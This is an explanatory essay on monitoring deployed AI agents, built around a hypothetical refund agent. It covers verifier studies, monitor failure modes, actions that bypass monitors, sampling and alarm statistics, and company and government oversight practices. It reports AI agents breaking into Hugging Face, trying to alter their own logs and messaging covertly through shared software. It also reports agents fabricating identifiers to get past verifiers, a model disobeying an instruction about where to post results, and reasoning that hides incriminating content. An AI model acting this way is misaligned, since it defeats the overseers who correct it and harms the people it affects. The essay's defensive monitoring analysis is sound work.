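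Recordings also can't be used to test rules about information they lack. Neither benchmark has real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own traces to test time limits like the one in R2. They found approvals in τ-bench, where the customer takes part throughout. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so none of these benchmarks supports a full test on its own.

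### The verifier tax

Live tests can show what happens after a block. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports such a test on τ-bench, where a verifier checked each proposed action against the policy before execution. The study separates the tasks that an agent completes into two groups:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

The unsafe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes by breaking the policy. The study also tracks how often the verifier intervenes and how often the agent recovers after a block.

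In *The Verifier Tax*, Dantas and colleagues report that with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, the system blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. When the policy required the agent to identify a customer, agents often made up an identifier, and when the verifier blocked it, they made up another. The paper calls these attempts "integrity leaks" and proposes stricter checks that such details come from real data. Agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier.

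Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between 94% and 5%. If the verifier has an independent 94% chance of catching each forbidden action, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 46% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If the verifier blocks all ten, the run is safe, but the customer still has no refund.

Dantas and colleagues read the result as evidence that enforcement lowers the safe success rate. They give this claim their lowest grade of certainty because it comes from a single unreplicated study. The claim also needs a further explanation, because a run that would have been a safe success contains no forbidden actions for an accurate verifier to block. Blocking can turn unsafe successes into failures, but that lowers only the overall success rate. The verifier would have to do something else to lower the safe success rate, such as reject permitted actions or use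 up the agent's time. A rate below 5% could also mean that the agents rarely succeeded safely even without enforcement.

#### Studies that found no such cost

In contrast, Kamath and colleagues found that Agent-C raised the safe success rate for all five models in both domains, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks was only about the size of the variation between trials. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that checks before execution can increase task success. Its checks were small Python programs that examined a call's details and the database. By blocking wrong actions that couldn't be undone, the programs left the agent with a task it could still complete.

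The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Agent-C has the model generate another call at once and describes the failure if it runs out of attempts. A system that only refuses leaves the agent to find a permitted route by itself.
- Some rules in Agent-C require the order to belong to the customer whom the agent has identified. A made-up identifier fails this check, but the agent can recover by looking up the real one.
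- The agents had different abilities. Even without a guardrail, the three Qwen3 models achieved safe success rates of only 11% to 26%, so a low rate with a verifier isn't surprising for small models.
- The checks probably made different errors, and a verifier that often rejects permitted actions will stop good runs.

The DynaGuard results support the last explanation. On the same retail tasks and with the same three Qwen3 models as agents, DynaGuard lowered every model's safe success rate, from 25.5% to 9.6% for the largest, while Agent-C and AgentSpec raised it. DynaGuard's verdicts came from a language model and the others' from formal rules, so wrong rejections are a likely cause, though Kamath and colleagues didn't count them.

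The guardrail raised the smallest Qwen3 model's safe success rate on retail tasks from 11.3% to 42.1%. It can return the model to an earlier point in a call. With that feature switched off and the model prompted again from the start, the rate was still 36.5%. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as accurate rules or the chance to try again.

No study varied the verifier's accuracy, the reaction to a block and the agent's ability separately, so their separate contributions are unknown. The shop could measure them for its own agent by running the same tasks with and without the monitor and recording safe successes, unsafe successes, wrong rejections and recoveries. If the agent gives up after most blocks, improving the error message may help more than improving the rule.

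### Delay

Simple checks add very little time. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors attached and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. But those monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures cover the connecting software and leave out judging time. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3 32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

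A two-minute delay may be acceptable for a refund, but not for a self-driving car. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) notes that a language model's prediction may take too long for driving or medical robots, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance. For the shop, the longest delay will probably come from waiting for a person to answer. If a supervisor takes an hour, the data behind the first verdict may be out of date, so the gate should check the refund again just before releasing it.

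### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, answer too late or miss an event, so the shop has to decide in advance what happens to the call. A system that *fails open* lets the call through, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. If the monitor is unavailable for 1% of 10,000 refund requests a month, failing open leaves 100 refunds unchecked, while failing closed delays 100 customers.

The shop can choose differently for each tool. It might fail closed for refunds, which are hard to recover, and fail open for delivery-date lookups. Agent-C in effect fails closed, because it accepts a call only if the solver finds that the run can still comply. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C discards the call.

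A missed event is harder to notice than a crash, because the monitor keeps giving verdicts. If it misses the approval at 09:06, it will reject the valid refund at 09:07, and if it misses a supervisor's withdrawal of an approval, it will allow a refund that it should block. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of sync when it detects a gap in the events, so that the system doesn't rely on an old state without warning.

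### Actions that bypass the monitor

An adapter covers only the calls that go through it. AgenticRV has adapters for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and for two standard protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents. If a developer adds a tool without a wrapper, or the agent writes code that contacts a service directly, no monitor receives the call. When the refund agent passes a task to another company's agent, the shop can block the request, but not the steps the other agent then takes.

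Such gaps are easy to leave by accident, as the three unchecked tools in the medical evacuation system showed. To find the gaps, a developer could list every way of causing an effect, such as moving money, and try each one with the monitor set to block everything.

A design is safer if it doesn't depend on a complete list of tools. The shop could keep the payment system's password in the adapter, where the agent can't get it, so that a direct call fails. It could also compare the bank's list of refunds with the monitor's log each night. A refund that appears only on the bank's list bypassed the monitor. The money has already gone by then, but the shop can find and close the route the agent used.

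## Monitoring deployed agents across many runs

A gate allows or blocks a single tool call. The shop also needs to know how often its deployed agent breaks the specification, whether that rate is rising, and whether customers bring cases that the five clauses don't cover. It can learn this only by looking across many runs, most of which nobody will read.

### From the log to a corrected specification

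Monitoring starts with a log that a program can search. Huo and colleagues point out that raw agent logs are unstructured text with no common format. Open-source tools such as Langfuse store model calls and tool calls as structured records, and the OpenTelemetry standard defines common conventions for such records. The refund agent's events are spread over a payment system, a mail server and an approval log, so every record from a run needs the same run number. Each record also needs the versions of the agent's model, its instructions, the specification and the judge, so that people can later tell which rules were in force and what changed just before violations rose.

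Logs used to monitor an agent should be stored where the agent can't write to them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs, although no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

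With a usable log, the shop could process each month's runs in four steps:

1. Ordinary code checks every run against R1 to R3. A looser filter picks out runs with warning signs, such as a customer who complains or a refund that took several attempts.
2. A language-model judge reads the runs that the filter picked and a random sample of the rest.
3. A person reads the runs that the judge failed or left undecided, and some that it passed.
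4. The shop corrects whatever was at fault, which may be the agent, the labeller, the judge or the specification.

Cost determines how many runs the judge checks. At 5 cents a run, judging 1,000,000 runs costs $50,000, while judging 10,000 runs selected by a filter and 5,000 chosen at random costs $750. The shop may not need a large model to judge rules about the order of events. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, which introduced TRAC, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) argue that small labelling models combined with temporal logic make such audits affordable for companies without the budget for the largest models.

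The fourth step matters because some runs pass every check and are still wrong. Suppose a supervisor approves a $250 refund on order 204. Later the customer returns a second item from the same order, and the agent refunds another $210 without asking for approval. The shop chose reading A of R2, under which a supervisor must approve each refund. But the formula compares only order numbers, so the first approval satisfies it for both refunds. A reviewer who notices this can change the formula to compare refund numbers instead, and the shop can run the new formula on stored logs to find earlier refunds that passed for the same reason. If the shop had changed the policy itself, it would have to judge older runs by the policy in force at the time.

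The run should also become a test. Huo and colleagues note that developers inspect traces in tools separate from their test software, and rarely turn what they see into automated checks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods, and that existing evaluations had missed. In one, someone had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI built new evaluations from such failures and reports that improving on them made the model safer in use, though it doesn't say by how much.

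### Random and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection, so the shop can use the sample to estimate a rate. If reviewers find 60 violations of R5 in 1,000 random runs, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 7.5%. If a judge gave the verdicts instead, the shop would also have to correct for the judge's errors.

Random sampling often misses rare violations. If 100 of 1,000,000 runs leak a customer's data, a random sample of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

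A targeted sample concentrates on runs where violations are more likely. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much this can help. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but had turned shared software into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. A reviewer with time for only a few runs would have done well to start with those tasks. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be requests that the policy doesn't let it grant.

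The drawback is that the violation rate in a targeted sample applies only to the kind of run that was targeted. The shop can still estimate the overall rate if it samples both groups and weights each by its size. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 runs, and reviewers read 500 random runs from each group:

| Group | Runs | Violations in 500 reviewed | Estimated violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
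| Flagged | 10,000 | 45 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 46 | 2,880 |

The estimated rate is 0.29%. Dividing 46 by 1,000 would have given 4.6%, which is 16 times too high. More than two-thirds of the estimate comes from a single run in the unflagged group, and the 95% confidence interval for that group is about 50 to 11,000 violations. Reviewers would have to read more of the unflagged runs to narrow that interval. This is tedious, but a team that reads only flagged runs never learns which violations its filter misses.

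### When nearly every alarm is false

Rare violations cause a second difficulty, known as the base-rate problem. Take the 1,000,000 runs with 100 leaks, and a check with a sensitivity of 0.90 that raises a false alarm on 1% of compliant runs. It catches 90 leaks. But there are 999,900 compliant runs, so it also raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = s × v / (s × v + f × (1 − v))

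where *s* is the sensitivity, *v* the violation rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When violations are this rare, raising the sensitivity to 1 would barely change the result, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 8%.

Another way to cut false alarms is to run a second check on the flagged runs. If it has the same error rates and errs independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 100 of the false ones:

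| Design | Leaks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Alarm only if two independent checks agree | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Same, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Alarm if either of two independent checks objects | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 11 minutes per task. At that rate, one check would lead to 1,850 hours of review. Two independent checks would reduce this to 33 hours but miss nine more leaks.

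Two language-model judges that read the same messages would probably give the shop results closer to the third row. If one judge flags the product name "Daniel lamp" as a leaked name, the other may too. Checks are more likely to err independently when they use different evidence, as the text and data-flow checks on R4 do. The shop can measure how much the errors overlap by counting how many of the first check's known false alarms the second one repeats.

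### Detecting a change in the rate

An LTL formula is evaluated on a single run, so it can't express a violation rate across many runs. Joining the runs into one long trace doesn't help, because a monitor compiled from an LTL formula has a fixed number of states and can't count without limit. To decide whether fewer than 1% of a week's refunds broke R2, a monitor has to count refunds and violations, and a week can contain any number of either. If the window always held exactly 50 events, a formula could in principle list every permitted pattern, but it would be enormous. Alamdari and colleagues' general definition of an assessment allows both kinds of result, since it assigns each sequence of inputs and outputs a value that can be a verdict or a statistic about how often events occur.

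Suppose a judge reads 2,000 random runs each week and usually flags 5% of them, or 100. The count varies even when nothing has changed, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7. A *control chart* plots the weekly count between two limits, usually three standard deviations from the average. Here the limits are 71 and 129, and the shop investigates any week when the count falls outside them.

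The limits must be this wide because the shop checks the chart every week. If a steady agent stayed within the limits 95% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). With limits of three standard deviations, it is about 13%. But wide limits also make the chart slow to detect small changes. If the flagged rate rises to 6%, or 120 runs, the chance of crossing the upper limit is about 19% each week, so the shop would wait about five weeks on average for an alarm.

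A *cumulative sum* chart picks up small, lasting changes by adding up each week's excess. With *x* for this week's count and 110 as a reference value halfway between 100 and 120, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 110)

Weekly counts of 118, 121 and 117 produce totals of 8, 19 and 26. If the shop sets the alarm at 25, it goes off in the third week, although no weekly count came near 129. False alarms from a steady agent would be years apart on average.

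For serious violations the shop may not want to wait until the end of the week. A sequential test updates after every run. Suppose a 1% rate is acceptable and a 2% rate is not. A number L starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each compliant run multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The shop raises an alarm when L reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the chance that L *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the shop watches. Eight violations in 200 runs would be enough:

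L = 2⁸ × (0.98/0.99)¹⁹² ≈ 36

One weakness is that a long good period drives L close to zero, and a later rise takes a long time to bring it back up. The cumulative sum never falls below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay its response to a later rise.

The total number of violations can also hide a change in severity. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, had risen sharply. A single chart of all violations would have looked reassuring, so the shop should chart serious violations, such as leaked addresses, separately from minor ones, such as curt replies.

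### Changes that only look like worse behaviour

All these methods detect a change in the number of flags. The agent may have nothing to do with it.

**The judge changed.** Suppose the true violation rate stays at 5% and the judge's sensitivity at 0.90, but a new version of the judge has a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.97. The flagged rate rises from 7.35% to 9.25%. The shop can detect the change by having both versions judge the same runs for a while.

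**The customers changed.** Suppose the agent breaks R5 in 20% of conversations about hardship and 2% of others. If hardship conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the total after Christmas, the overall rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6%, even though the agent behaves as before. Charting the rate separately for each type of request shows this. A larger share of customers still get poor treatment, so the rise is a reason to improve how the agent handles hardship, but not to undo its latest update.

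**The agent changed in a way that affects detection.** OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts this as better alignment, but the same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in the reasoning text it writes before it acts, so some of the drop could come from weaker detection. To tell better alignment from weaker detection, people would have to label a random sample of unflagged runs from both models.

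When the shop updates its own agent, it can give the new version to a random half of customers and compare the halves in the same week. Both versions then serve similar customers, and the same judge scores them. The judge may still be more accurate on one version than the other, so the shop needs labelled runs from each.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies described their monitoring in the summer of 2026, after failures that their earlier arrangements had missed. They mostly describe monitoring internal use, training and evaluations, where their agents often run without the safeguards that customers get.

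OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low-severity. The post doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out. If OpenAI based its rating on that, the rating understates the harm the command could have done.

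OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt people less. It also says it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. But it did not publish the number of runs or the monitor's sensitivity after tuning.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a broader goal of monitoring the reasoning text of every workload in which a model has access to tools. Its monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and similar behaviour. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the team can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, it is expected to pause the activity. By September, OpenAI had extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using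 work in Astra's external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this claim, and an incident is easier to recognise once its details are known. Staff also have to act on alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and that the company failed to act on several warning signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet in late May. The rule that staff must pause unless they can rule out a real problem is therefore probably the more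 important change, but it works only if false alarms are few. A team that received 10,089 severe alerts, of which 90 were real, could not keep pausing for each one.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a sample gives an estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it will usually miss a handful of serious incidents among thousands of runs. Since then, the company has added a classifier to its evaluation environments. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its monitoring of stored transcripts to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

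According to the same post, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Those reviewers were checking training tasks rather than customers' runs, but reviewers of a refund agent could easily make the same mistake, especially if nearly every alarm they have seen was false. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The shop could also mix known violations into the reviewers' queue and count how many they dismiss.

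### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a *post-market monitoring system*, which collects and analyses data on how the AI performs throughout its life. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that use a high-risk system must monitor it too, and keep its logs for at least six months. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

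An agent that only handles a shop's refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so these duties wouldn't bind the shop. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. But The Next Web notes that the European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI used that model only for internal research.

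The United States has guidance but no comparable general duty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The result describes open problems more than it gives instructions. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. A summary by the consultancy Iason lists difficulties that the refund shop would also face, including logs scattered over several systems, a shortage of reliable correct answers, and changes in a model's behaviour over time.

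More specific advice came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires of federal agencies. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should define each agent's permitted scope, have people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors, and decide in advance what to shut down if a monitor fails. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors and logging work.

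The document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's rules or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for instance through an instruction hidden in an email. If such an email made the refund agent pay out $500 without approval, the payment would break R2, but a shop that counted only control incidents would miss it.

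In November, NIST reported on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. The original log may then be the only evidence. In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices in the guidance include coordinating with affected parties, but companies don't have to adopt them.

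### Privacy and outside verification

Thorough monitoring conflicts with privacy. The refund agent's logs contain addresses, purchases and messages about unpaid rent, and each added judge or reviewer means more parties can see them. Using another company's model as the judge also sends this data outside the shop.

Before the judge reads a run, the shop can replace each customer's details with a consistent label, such as "address of customer A". The judge can then see that a message to customer B contains customer A's address without learning the address itself. Removing all names and addresses would make R4 impossible to check, because the judge couldn't tell whose details a message contained. Labels won't hide identifying descriptions in free text, such as "the retired teacher at the end of your road". The shop could also delete logs of ordinary runs after 90 days and keep flagged runs longer,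 but it could then apply a corrected rule only to the last 90 days of ordinary runs.

Privacy is also one reason outsiders rarely see the logs. Almost everything known about the monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. Alamdari and colleagues cite studies of AI auditing in general that found limited access to models and data, and no widely adopted standards.

METR (2026) did conduct an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that METR read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own timeline starts earlier, with agents first writing files to the shared software on 20 April and using it to reach outside computers on 26 May. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent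 METR review of its own incidents.

An auditor estimating a violation rate has to choose which runs to examine, because a company that picks them can leave out the worst ones without falsifying anything. The auditor also has to check that the log is complete. For the refund agent, this means comparing the log with the bank's list of refunds before drawing a random sample of runs.
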